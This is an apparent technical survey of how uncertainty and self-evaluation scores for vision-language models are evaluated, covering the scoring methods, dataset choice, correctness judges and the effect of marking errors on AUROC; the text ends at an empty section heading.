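# Evaluating uncertainty and self-evaluation methods for vision-language models: datasets, metrics and comparison across datasets

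## What is tested when a model judges its own answers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. Papers also call it a large vision-language model (LVLM) or multimodal LLM. A common test is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives a picture and a question about it, and an evaluator compares its reply with a reference answer. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its main test questions from VizWiz, a VQA dataset in which blind people took the photos and asked the questions, and crowd workers supplied ten answers to each question.

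In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a second module maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model receives the image vectors together with the question (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *VAUQ*) and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A number called the temperature controls how it picks. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token; at 1, it draws tokens at the probabilities it computed. Although the image is part of the input, the answer need not depend on it. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a VLM can write a fluent, confident and even correct answer from language patterns alone.

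Wrong answers usually read just like right ones, so researchers give each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score is the reverse. With a usable score, a system can decide when to decline to answer, ask the user to retake a blurred photo or rephrase a vague question, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. In the hospital setting of *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026), that person is a clinician.

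Self-evaluation scores an answer using only signals from the model that gave it. Park and colleagues define it as a function s(x, y) that takes the input x (image and question) and the answer y and returns a number between 0 and 1. The system flags the answer as wrong if s(x, y) reaches a threshold τ. Many scores in use can exceed 1, but a threshold still works because it only requires that answers can be ranked. To test the score, researchers do need an outside judge to determine which answers were wrong.

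### What goes into a result

Any published figure for an uncertainty score rests on five ingredients:

1. The setting: one model answering one dataset under one prompt and one way of generating answers.
2. The correctness function, which is the rule or judge that marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The score.
4. The metric, which turns a list of scores and marks into a single number.
5. The way in which the researchers combine results from several settings, for example by averaging.

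Only the score is being studied, but changing any of the other components can change the result. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) involved many decisions, most of which another team could reasonably have made differently. The researchers ran twelve open-weight VLMs (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets, using one dataset twice, once asking for short answers and once for long ones. They set the temperature to 0.1 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark every answer against the reference. Their averages give each set of questions equal weight, so the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench count as much as the 2,017 of ScienceQA.

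### Asking the model

Asking the model about its own confidence takes the least computation. For verbalized confidence, the model is prompted to write a number next to its answer, and the uncertainty score is 1 minus that number. Seifi and colleagues added the instruction to "rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" and prescribed an output format. For verbal abstention, they told the model to return "unknown" if it could not answer confidently, and the score is 1 for an abstention and 0 for anything else. Both requests are in the same prompt as the question, so they may also change the answer.

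Stated confidence scores are attractive because they need only the model's text. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) traces their popularity in VLM research to a 2023 finding on language models tuned with human feedback, whose stated confidence can match their accuracy better than sampling-based estimates do. The VLMs that Seifi and colleagues tested did much worse. They failed to follow the format in 9.6% of replies. Among the remaining replies, 80.7% gave the maximum confidence, so the score could not separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones.

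Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, describe VLMs that write in their reasoning that they should recheck, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. In the models and training methods they examined, stated confidence was largely independent of the reasoning's content, and the usual metrics do not reveal this.

P(true) also puts a question to the model, but reads the reply from its token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it for text-only models. The model first answers. It then receives the question again with its own answer and has to choose between (A) True and (B) False. With p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities of the two options,

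P(true) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(true). If the model puts 0.60 on A, 0.20 on B and the rest on other tokens, P(true) is 0.75.

P(true) refers to several procedures, so two papers that report it may have tested rather different things. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgements when they first showed the model five of its own sampled answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, the P(true) values they obtained were mostly near 0.5. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put up to 20 examples with known outcomes into the prompt, which makes their version partly a trained method. Seifi and colleagues used no examples and added up the probabilities of all spellings of each option.

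### Reading the token probabilities

The probabilities that the model computed while writing the answer already carry information. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the chosen token was:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

NLL = −log p(chosen token)

Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.80 whichever token the model writes. The NLL is 0.36 if it writes the most likely token and 2.30 if it writes the least likely.

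An answer usually has many tokens, so the evaluator takes the mean or maximum of their uncertainty scores. The choice matters for an answer like "The bus on the left is number 14", where most of the uncertainty may come from a single token and the mean would understate it. Fazla and colleagues tested three measures on multiple-choice questions: the mean negative log-likelihood (NLL), the maximum NLL, and the NLL of the token that names the chosen option.

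At temperature 0.1, the first of the three probabilities above rises to more than 0.99999 and the others fall to almost zero. The entropy drops from 0.80 to about 0.00005, so most of the signal is lost. Seifi and colleagues therefore generated a second answer at temperature 1 and used it only to compute the score. They could not rescale the numbers stored from the first answer, because a different token at any position changes every distribution after it.

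### Comparing several answers

Token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has a high entropy over tokens and no doubt about the city. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed for text-only models, removes the wording in three steps. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, at temperature 1. A second model groups the answers by meaning: two answers belong together if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups C,

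SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

The standard version computes P(C) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. The discrete version uses the fraction of answers that fall in the group. If seven of ten answers mean "blue", two "green" and one "grey", the fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the semantic entropy is 0.80.

Grouping the answers requires an outside model, so the method is not purely self-evaluation, though that model only compares meanings and does not check whether an answer is true. A more serious limit is that answers can agree and still be wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and state that it does not address errors a model makes consistently.

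The grouping is also all or nothing. In one of their examples the sampled answers gave the launch of a television service as either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The method put these into different groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Kernel language entropy, from Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. It treats the sampled answers as points in a graph, and the weight W between two points is larger when the answers are closer in meaning. From the weights follows a matrix L = D − W, where D holds each point's total weight on its diagonal. The method then computes

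K = e^(−tL), scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1

KLE = −Σ λ log λ, summed over the eigenvalues λ of K.

The constant t controls how far similarity spreads through the graph. Seifi and colleagues set t to 0.3 and let W be the number of directions (0, 1 or 2) in which one answer implies the other. With two sampled answers, the score is 0.69 if neither implies the other, the same as the semantic entropy of two equal groups. It is 0.65 for the two dates, where the full date implies the year but not the reverse, and 0.54 for two answers with the same meaning. Two answers are too few for the score to fall far, but ten answers with the same meaning score about 0.15, when the maximum for ten is 2.30. Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their score, which can always be computed without token probabilities.

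### Training a probe

The last family gives up on reading uncertainty directly and learns to predict it. While a VLM processes its input, each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector h and returns a confidence

c = σ(f(h)),

where f is the trained function and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 questions from the VQA dataset GQA, each labelled with whether the VLM had answered correctly. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the VLM has written anything. Such a probe predicts whether the model will get the question right and cannot tell one possible answer from another, whereas other probes read the hidden states of the finished answer. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained an early version that they named P(IK),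 for "I know", noted an ambiguity in this: the classifier may learn how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows.

A probe's results also depend on the questions it was trained on. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, it gave uniformly low values on Lambada, a test of completing passages of text. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler probe was less accurate when the test questions came from a dataset outside its training data. Even when the test questions come from a dataset it was trained on, a probe does not always do better than the model's output confidence. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 12 pairings of VLM and task, and the probe, which used the model's hidden states, did better in 7.

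Some recent scores build on these families by comparing the model's behaviour with and without parts of the image, as Park and colleagues do.

### Access and cost

The families differ in what they need from the model and how many times they run it. The counts below include the run that produces the answer.

| Score | Access needed | Model runs per answer | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, verbal abstention | Text | 1 | None |
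| P(true) | Token probabilities | 2 | None, or a few in the prompt |
| Token entropy, NLL | Token probabilities | 1, or 2 with a separate run at temperature 1 | None |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Text; token probabilities for the standard version | 11 | None |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | Text | 11 | None |
| Trained probe | Hidden states | 1, plus the small probe | Often thousands |

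These counts come from Seifi and colleagues, except the probe's, and they exclude the model that compares meanings. For ten samples, that model may have to make up to 90 comparisons per question, though it can be much smaller than the VLM.

Access to token probabilities often limits which methods can be tested, because companies that offer closed models (those available only through a paid interface) frequently hide them. Wang and colleagues could compute only scores based on sampled answers for Google's Gemini models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them only after turning reasoning off. According to Anthropic's documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities.

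Some closed models do provide token probabilities. Fazla and colleagues computed token-probability scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, and GPT-4's probabilities became available only after Farquhar and colleagues had run their experiments. Because access varies between models, a comparison across open and closed models either leaves out P(true), token entropy and probes or tests different scores on different models.

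### Ten answers and three questions

This invented example shows how the metrics are calculated. A VLM answers ten questions, and some method gives each answer a confidence. Six answers are right, so the accuracy is 60%.

| Answer | Confidence | Uncertainty score (1 − confidence) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Right |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Right |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Right |
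| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wrong |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Right |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wrong |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Right |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Wrong |

How good these confidences are depends on their purpose. One purpose is to rank the answers, with the wrong ones towards the bottom. The confidences in the table do this moderately well, though answer 3 is the most out of place. The usual metric for ranking, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

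Halving the confidence scores would matter a great deal to a user who reads them as probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that about eight in ten answers with a confidence near 0.8 are right. The chief metrics for calibration are expected calibration error and the Brier score. A method can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones. For example, if six of ten answers are right and the method gives all ten a confidence of 0.60, its confidence matches the accuracy exactly but doesn't rank the answers. A method can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. In tests by Fazla and colleagues, option-token NLL was among the best methods at ranking on 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several of them.

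The remaining test is whether the score supports a decision to abstain. Someone has to choose a cutoff before knowing which answers are wrong, and decide how many errors are tolerable. In the table, any cutoff at or below 0.92 accepts answer 3. Metrics for abstention weigh the share of questions answered against the error rate among them, so they depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. A method that ranks answers better can still do worse at a fixed cutoff. On 200 questions that call for a full-sentence reply, Seifi and colleagues found that P(true) ranked the answers better than verbal abstention did. But when they fixed one cutoff per method in advance, verbal abstention correctly classified 76% of the answers as right or wrong, and P(true) 71%.

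## Choosing the datasets

Verbal abstention beat P(true) at a fixed cutoff on 200 questions from FSVQA, a dataset whose reference answers are full sentences. On MMMU, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions, Seifi and colleagues found that P(true) at its fixed cutoff did better than every other method they tried, including verbal abstention. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets might recommend the wrong method for the other.

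### The common datasets

Researchers built most of the datasets below to measure how well VLMs answer questions, and others later used them to test uncertainty scores. A separate group of datasets contains deliberately unanswerable or ambiguous questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Answer format | Typical answer | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 214,354 | Free-form | A word or two | Recognizing things in everyday photos |
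| VizWiz | – | Free-form | A word or two | Making sense of photos taken by blind people |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 2–4 options | An option | School science, often with a diagram |
| MMMU | 825 | 2–9 options | An option | College-level knowledge in 30 disciplines |
| MM-Vet | 218 | Free-form | A few words, or several sentences on request | Combining skills such as reading text, arithmetic and general knowledge |
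| FSVQA | 200 | Free-form | One sentence | Recognizing things in everyday photos |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | Free-form | Several sentences | Describing and explaining an image |
| ViLP | 600 | Free-form | A word or two | Trusting the image when it contradicts common knowledge |
| VisualCoT | 1,500 | Free-form | Short | Finding the part of the image that holds the evidence |
| CVBench | 2,638 | Options | An option | Counting, spatial relations, depth and distance |
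| GMAI-MMBench | – | Options | An option | Interpreting medical images |

These are the numbers of questions that three studies used. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for VQAv2. The figures for ViLP, VisualCoT and CVBench come from Park and colleagues, and the rest come from Seifi and colleagues. None of the three studies used VizWiz or GMAI-MMBench.

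A dataset's name does not identify which questions an evaluation used, because the evaluation may cover only a subset. ScienceQA has more than 21,000 questions, of which Seifi and colleagues used 2,017 from the validation split. Park and colleagues drew 1,500 questions from VisualCoT and used two of the three images that ViLP provides for each of its 300 questions. Two teams can therefore report results on VisualCoT without using any of the same questions. Publishing the identifiers of the sampled questions, as Seifi and colleagues do for their FSVQA subset, lets others evaluate on the same ones.

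Dataset size matters more for evaluating uncertainty than for measuring accuracy, because a ranking metric compares wrong answers with right ones and is only as reliable as the smaller group. The models that Seifi and colleagues tested were right on 56.6% of LLaVA-Bench on average, which leaves about 26 wrong answers per model. On ScienceQA, a larger dataset, they gave about 305 wrong answers each, even though their accuracy was much higher. A small dataset is also hard to split. Seifi and colleagues drew up to 60 questions from each dataset to set their cutoffs and then tested on the full sets. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so all of its test questions had also been used to set the cutoffs. The effect is probably modest, since each method had one cutoff for all datasets.

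### How little the suites overlap

Two further studies show how much the choice of datasets varies. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with prediction sets, which are sets of answer options built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained models to state their confidence in what they see separately from their confidence in their reasoning.

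| Study | Datasets in the main results |
|---|---|
| Seifi and colleagues | ScienceQA, MMMU, MM-Vet, FSVQA, LLaVA-Bench |
| Park and colleagues | ViLP, MM-Vet, VisualCoT, CVBench |
| Azad and colleagues | ScienceQA, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, AI2D, MathVision, WorldMedQAV |
| Xiao and colleagues | DynaMath, Geo3K, MathVerse, MathVerse-V, MathVision, MathVista, WeMath, LogicVista, CLEVR, A-OKVQA, MMK12, MMMU-Pro, ViRL-39K |

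The four suites contain 23 datasets between them. Five of these (ScienceQA, MMMU, MM-Vet, MMMU-Pro and MathVision) appear in two suites, and none appears in three. VLM-UQBench would be a fifth suite, built around VizWiz, which is not in the other four.

The four studies also differ in the models they test. Two published numbers are directly comparable only if both studies ran the same model on the same data. The main results contain only one such overlap, where the Seifi and Park studies both tested InternVL3.5-8B on MM-Vet. Even there, GPT-4o marked the answers in one study and GPT-5 in the other.

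This matters because results can differ enormously from one dataset to the next. Xiao and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of stated confidence, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-4B before they trained it, the error was 0.022 on A-OKVQA and 0.794 on MathVision. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are, because a model that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated on any dataset where it is nearly always right. The model got 84% of the questions right on A-OKVQA and 17% on MathVision.

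A dataset that is too easy or too hard can also hide differences between methods. Seifi and colleagues measured, among other things, the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. On ScienceQA, average accuracy was 84.9%, so many models met that limit by answering everything, and almost all methods averaged between 0.90 and 0.95. On MMMU, average accuracy was 45.8%, and no method got above 0.20. Neither dataset helps much in choosing the best method for this purpose.

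### Multiple choice or free-form answers

Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing the chosen option with the answer key. A free-form answer needs a judge, usually another language model, and the judge's mistakes affect the results. However, multiple-choice marking counts lucky guesses as correct.

Suppose a VLM knows the answer to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. About ten guesses will be right. An uncertainty score that recognized every guess would give these ten answers the same high value as the 30 wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half. Here it would be

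60/70 × 1 + 10/70 × 0.5 = 0.93,

although the score has made no mistake about what the model knows. With two options instead of four, 20 guesses would be right and AUROC would be 0.88.

Multiple-choice options raise accuracy by more than guessing alone would explain. Joshi and colleagues removed the options from AI2D, a dataset of questions about science diagrams, and had a language model judge the free-form answers. Average accuracy over 27 VLMs fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. If the models had known 40.53% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, they would have scored about 55% with the options present. Guessing therefore explains roughly 15 of the 37 percentage points. The rest presumably comes from clues in the options and from questions that become vague without them. Because of this vagueness, the researchers left MMBench and MME-RealWorld in multiple-choice form.

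Benchmarks that had to keep multiple-choice options used circular evaluation. The model answers each question several times with the options in rotated positions and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, this cuts the chance of passing by guessing from 25% to 0.4%. The method suits a test of accuracy better than a test of uncertainty, because it produces four answers, each with its own uncertainty score, and the evaluator must decide which to assess.

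Seifi and colleagues checked whether the question format changes which methods do best by removing the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU. Average accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but the same three methods led in both formats: maximum token entropy at temperature 1, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy. Their AUROCs were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73 with options and 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 without. The answers stayed short, so this result may not hold for longer answers.

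The number of answer options also matters if the metric is prediction set size. For InternVL3-8B, Azad and colleagues report an average of 7.4 options per set on MMMU-Pro and 1.6 on ScienceQA. MMMU-Pro is harder, but its questions also have up to ten options, so its prediction sets can be much larger.

### Questions that models can answer without the image

Some questions in vision-language datasets can be answered without the image. VQAv2 includes the question "What color is the toilet?", and a model that never sees the photo can answer "white" and will usually be right. Joshi and colleagues describe two other kinds of question that don't need the image. Some rely on general knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through, and others contain all the information needed to answer them, such as how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30.

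Such questions distort a test of uncertainty because the model can answer them correctly, and with low uncertainty, from language patterns alone. An uncertainty score that ignores the image then gets full credit. ViLP makes this effect visible by pairing each question with one image that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and colleagues found that token entropy reached an AUROC of 83.2% on the images that fit and 48.4% on those that did not, slightly worse than chance. Entropy would have looked like a good score on a dataset made up mostly of images that fit common knowledge.

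To find out how common these questions are, Joshi and colleagues gave 27 VLMs with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters only the text of each question. For most free-form datasets, including VQAv2, they removed a question if even one model answered it correctly. For most multiple-choice datasets, the threshold was five to eight models, to allow for guessing. This removed 54% of the questions across 33 datasets and 72% of those in the group they call General. VQAv2 supplies 97% of that group, so they must have removed between 71% and 74% of its questions.

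That figure, which the paper's abstract gives as "up to 70%", is better read as an upper limit on the share of VQAv2 questions that language patterns can solve than as a typical VLM's score without the images. A question counted toward the figure if just one of 27 models answered it correctly without the image. VQAv2 has many yes/no questions, and on each of these at least one of 27 random guessers would almost certainly be right.

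A more direct measure is how much accuracy falls when the image is removed. Joshi and colleagues found that it fell by 60.2 percentage points for counting and 42.3 for locating objects, but only 13.0 for mathematics and 14.9 for spatial reasoning. They attribute the small drops to language patterns. This explanation fits mathematics better than spatial reasoning, where most of the models answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly even with the image, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

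The questions left after filtering make up DatBench-Full, and DatBench is a smaller set selected from them to separate strong models from weak ones efficiently. In both sets, the filtering has a side effect that matters for uncertainty research. Under the strict rule, the toilet question stays only if the toilet is a color that none of the 27 models guessed. The obvious answer is thus nearly always wrong in the remaining VQAv2 questions, which is as unnatural as a dataset in which it is nearly always right. An evaluator can avoid either imbalance by keeping all the questions, running the model once without images, and reporting results separately for the questions it got right and wrong in that run.

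Even a question that needs the image may need very little of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Deleting a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%, while removing the image entirely dropped all seven to near chance. The vision encoder might explain the small drop if it had already spread information across the tokens before the deletion, so the researchers also edited the images themselves.

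They took questions whose right answer was "yes" and blacked out the object each question asked about. The models answered "yes" 93 to 99% of the time on the original images, 67 to 94% when the object's exact shape was blacked out, and 44 to 84% when a whole rectangle around it was blacked out. Some of these answers are reasonable, because a black outline in the right surroundings is still a fair clue. When the object was replaced with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases, which is harder to justify.

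Lan and colleagues also recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". This difference shrank when they removed the object, even where the answer stayed the same. Scores that use token probabilities can therefore detect a loss of evidence that accuracy does not reveal, but an evaluator will see this advantage only if the dataset includes images in which the evidence is weak or missing.

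### Wrong references and familiar questions

When a reference answer is wrong, a confident, correct reply counts as a confident error, which penalizes a good score. Some reference answers are also matters of opinion. For example, the FSVQA subset includes the question "Is the cat mad?" with the reference "Yes, the cat is mad."

To find bad questions, Joshi and colleagues collected those that every model had answered incorrectly and gave each one to GPT-5.2 with its image and reference answer. They discarded every question that GPT-5.2 flagged as ambiguous, having a wrong reference answer or needing a sharper image. This removed 3% of questions across all datasets, including 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, 4.2% of AI2D and 0.7% of VQAv2. The highest rates were in two parts of MME-RealWorld, which lost 49.8% of its video monitoring questions and 43.9% of its autonomous driving questions. The "up to 42%"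 in the paper's abstract is the rate for the whole spatial reasoning group, which includes both parts.

Prompting GPT-5.2 to reject a question when in doubt inflates the rates. But the search could not find wrong references that at least one model happened to match, which lowers them. With yes/no questions, at least one model nearly always matches, so the 0.7% for VQAv2 is weak evidence that its references are sound. Discarding blurred images may also not help when evaluating uncertainty, because a model should be uncertain about a photo that nobody can read.

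The model may also have been trained on public questions and their answers. It can then answer correctly and confidently from memory, which will make its uncertainty scores look better than they would on new questions. It is unclear how much this affects the datasets above. Joshi and colleagues mention leaked test questions as one possible reason why weaker models beat stronger ones on some items, but do not measure this.

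A milder version of the problem arises when test and training questions come from the same source. Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K, which is also one of their thirteen test datasets. After training, Qwen3-VL-4B had a calibration error of 0.026 on ViRL-39K, compared with an average of 0.098 over all thirteen. The model also answered a higher share of questions correctly on ViRL-39K than on average, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

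### Matching the suite to the purpose

For a system with known users, the most informative test is a sample of their questions, with answers in the form the system will give. Public datasets are a substitute. VizWiz is the natural choice for an assistant for blind people. GMAI-MMBench and WorldMedQAV, which pairs clinical images with multiple-choice questions, come closest to hospital use, though having a model pick option letters is a poor way to test one that will write reports.

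A general comparison of methods needs datasets that vary in answer length and difficulty, and enough wrong answers on each one. ScienceQA, MM-Vet and FSVQA together cover single options, short answers and full sentences. LLaVA-Bench has long answers but is too small to support strong conclusions. Running MM-Vet a second time with a request for long answers, as Seifi and colleagues did, partly makes up for this and shows the effect of answer length on the same questions. Including InternVL3.5-8B on MM-Vet would give a new study at least one result to compare with two earlier studies.

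To test a claim that a score uses the image, the suite should contain questions that can't be answered reliably from language patterns alone. ViLP's contradictory images and counting questions like those in CVBench are good candidates. VisualCoT also provides boxes marking the evidence, so an evaluator can cover that region and check whether the score changes. For a trained probe, the suite also needs at least one dataset from a different source than the training questions.

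## Deciding which answers count as correct

VQAv2 pairs a photo of a boat on a street with the question "What is ironic about this photo?" The reference answers include "boat on land", "boat is not in water" and "no water". The VLM BLIP-2 answered "there is a boat on the street". Most readers would accept that answer, but some of the usual correctness functions mark it correct and others mark it incorrect.

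| Correctness function | Result for "there is a boat on the street" | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same as no reference | Wrong |
| VQA accuracy | 0 of 10 people gave this answer | No credit |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L), threshold 0.3 | 0.40 | Right |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L), threshold 0.5 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Highest rating | Right |

The example, including the VQA accuracy and the judge's rating, comes from *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023). A scoring function that is too strict harms an evaluation in the same way as a wrong reference answer.

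### From exact match to a judge

Exact match checks whether the answer is identical to the reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. It is free and always gives the same result, but it marks a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the reference.

VQA accuracy softens this by using ten human answers per question. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, give the usual formula:

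Acc = min(number of matching human answers / 3, 1),

averaged over the ten ways of leaving out one human answer. One match earns 0.3, two earn 0.6, three earn 0.9, and four or more earn full credit. When they compute risk, Whitehead and colleagues count 1 − Acc as the error, so an answer with a credit of 0.6 adds 0.4 of an error. AUROC needs a plain right or wrong, so there the evaluator has to pick a cutoff. At 0.5, two matching people are enough.

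When VQA accuracy is wrong, it is usually too strict. Mañas and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of about 22,000 answers from four VLMs. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five accepted the answer but its VQA accuracy was below 0.5. In 1.7%, the workers rejected an answer with a high VQA accuracy. The researchers then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, allowing more than one cause each. In 34% the question had several good answers, in 28% the answer was more or less detailed than the references, and in 21% it was a synonym.

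Word overlap gives credit for shared words. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its F1 form is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference).

The closest reference to the boat answer is "boat on land", which shares the words "boat" and "on" with it, so F1 is 0.40. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses 0.3, and *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses 0.5. A better threshold would not solve the problem, because the wrong answer "there is a boat on the water" would also score 0.40.

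Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into vectors, then measures how close the vectors are. It can handle synonyms, but it often rates texts as similar when they differ in one decisive word. Mañas and colleagues give the example of "the man on the left" and "the man on the right". In their data, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.31 for BERTScore and 0.57 for SentenceBERT, two common embedding measures, compared with 0.60 for plain VQA accuracy.

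The last option is to have a language model grade the answer. Mañas and colleagues gave the model the question, the references, the VLM's answer and eight solved examples, and asked for a short rationale followed by a rating from 1 to 3. The ratings' correlation with human judgement was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for the open model Flan-T5. The models were not given the image, and adding a description of it made almost no difference overall. They could be too lenient, as when GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

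Most recent VLM studies use a model to judge whether answers are correct, and often only one. Like the Seifi and Park studies, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a single judge, in this case Llama-3.1-70B. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) also uses a language model to compare each answer with a set of valid references.

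A single mark doesn't show what kind of error the judge found. Seifi and colleagues point out that long answers can count as incorrect because they contain invented details, leave things out, or are overcautious non-answers. A token-probability score might detect an invented detail, but it gives little evidence that a sentence is missing.

### What random marking errors do to AUROC

Suppose a judge gets each mark wrong with probability p, whatever the answer's uncertainty score, and that half of the answers are really right. Let A be the true AUROC. To compute the measured AUROC, draw one answer marked wrong and one marked right. There are three cases:

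- Both marks are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The answer marked wrong has the higher score with probability A.
- Both marks are mistaken, with probability p². The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − A.
- One mark is mistaken, with probability 2p(1 − p). Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, so the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − p)² + (1 − A)p² + p(1 − p) = A(1 − 2p) + p.

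With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* and state that it assumes balanced classes.

Few datasets are balanced. Take 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, and the same judge. It marks 90 right answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as right. The group marked wrong now has 180 answers, and half of them are really right. The group marked right has 820, of which 10 are really wrong. If x is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and y the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, the same reasoning leads to

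measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − x − y).

Here x is 0.012 and y is 0.5, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65. With an equally good judge, it would be measured as 0.70 if the model's accuracy were 80%, and as 0.59 if it were 95%. Marking errors alone can therefore make a score look much worse on an easy dataset than on one of medium difficulty. The formula is symmetric, so the measured AUROC is distorted as much when the model gets 10% of answers right as when it gets 90% right.

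Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent general formula in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They call its error terms constant properties of the correctness function, but the terms are constant only within one setting. Like x and y, they are shares of the marked answers, so they change with the model's accuracy.

On an easy dataset, the type of error the judge makes also matters. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the true AUROC is 0.80. If the judge rejects 10% of the right answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC falls to 0.66. If it instead accepts 10% of the wrong answers, the AUROC stays at about 0.80. Strict scoring functions such as VQA accuracy err mainly by rejecting right answers, which is the more harmful error here.

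Given enough questions, random marking errors leave the order of the methods intact on any one dataset, because they shrink the distance between each method's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. A related result holds for training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with showing that optimizing AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same solution as on clean ones. But smaller gaps between methods are harder to tell from chance, and the order can change when an evaluator averages over datasets. Suppose method X leads Y by 0.05 on a dataset with 90% accuracy and trails by 0.04 on a balanced one, so X is slightly better on average. With 10% marking errors, the lead shrinks to 0.024 and the deficit to 0.032, so Y appears to be better.

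### When the score and the marking share a bias

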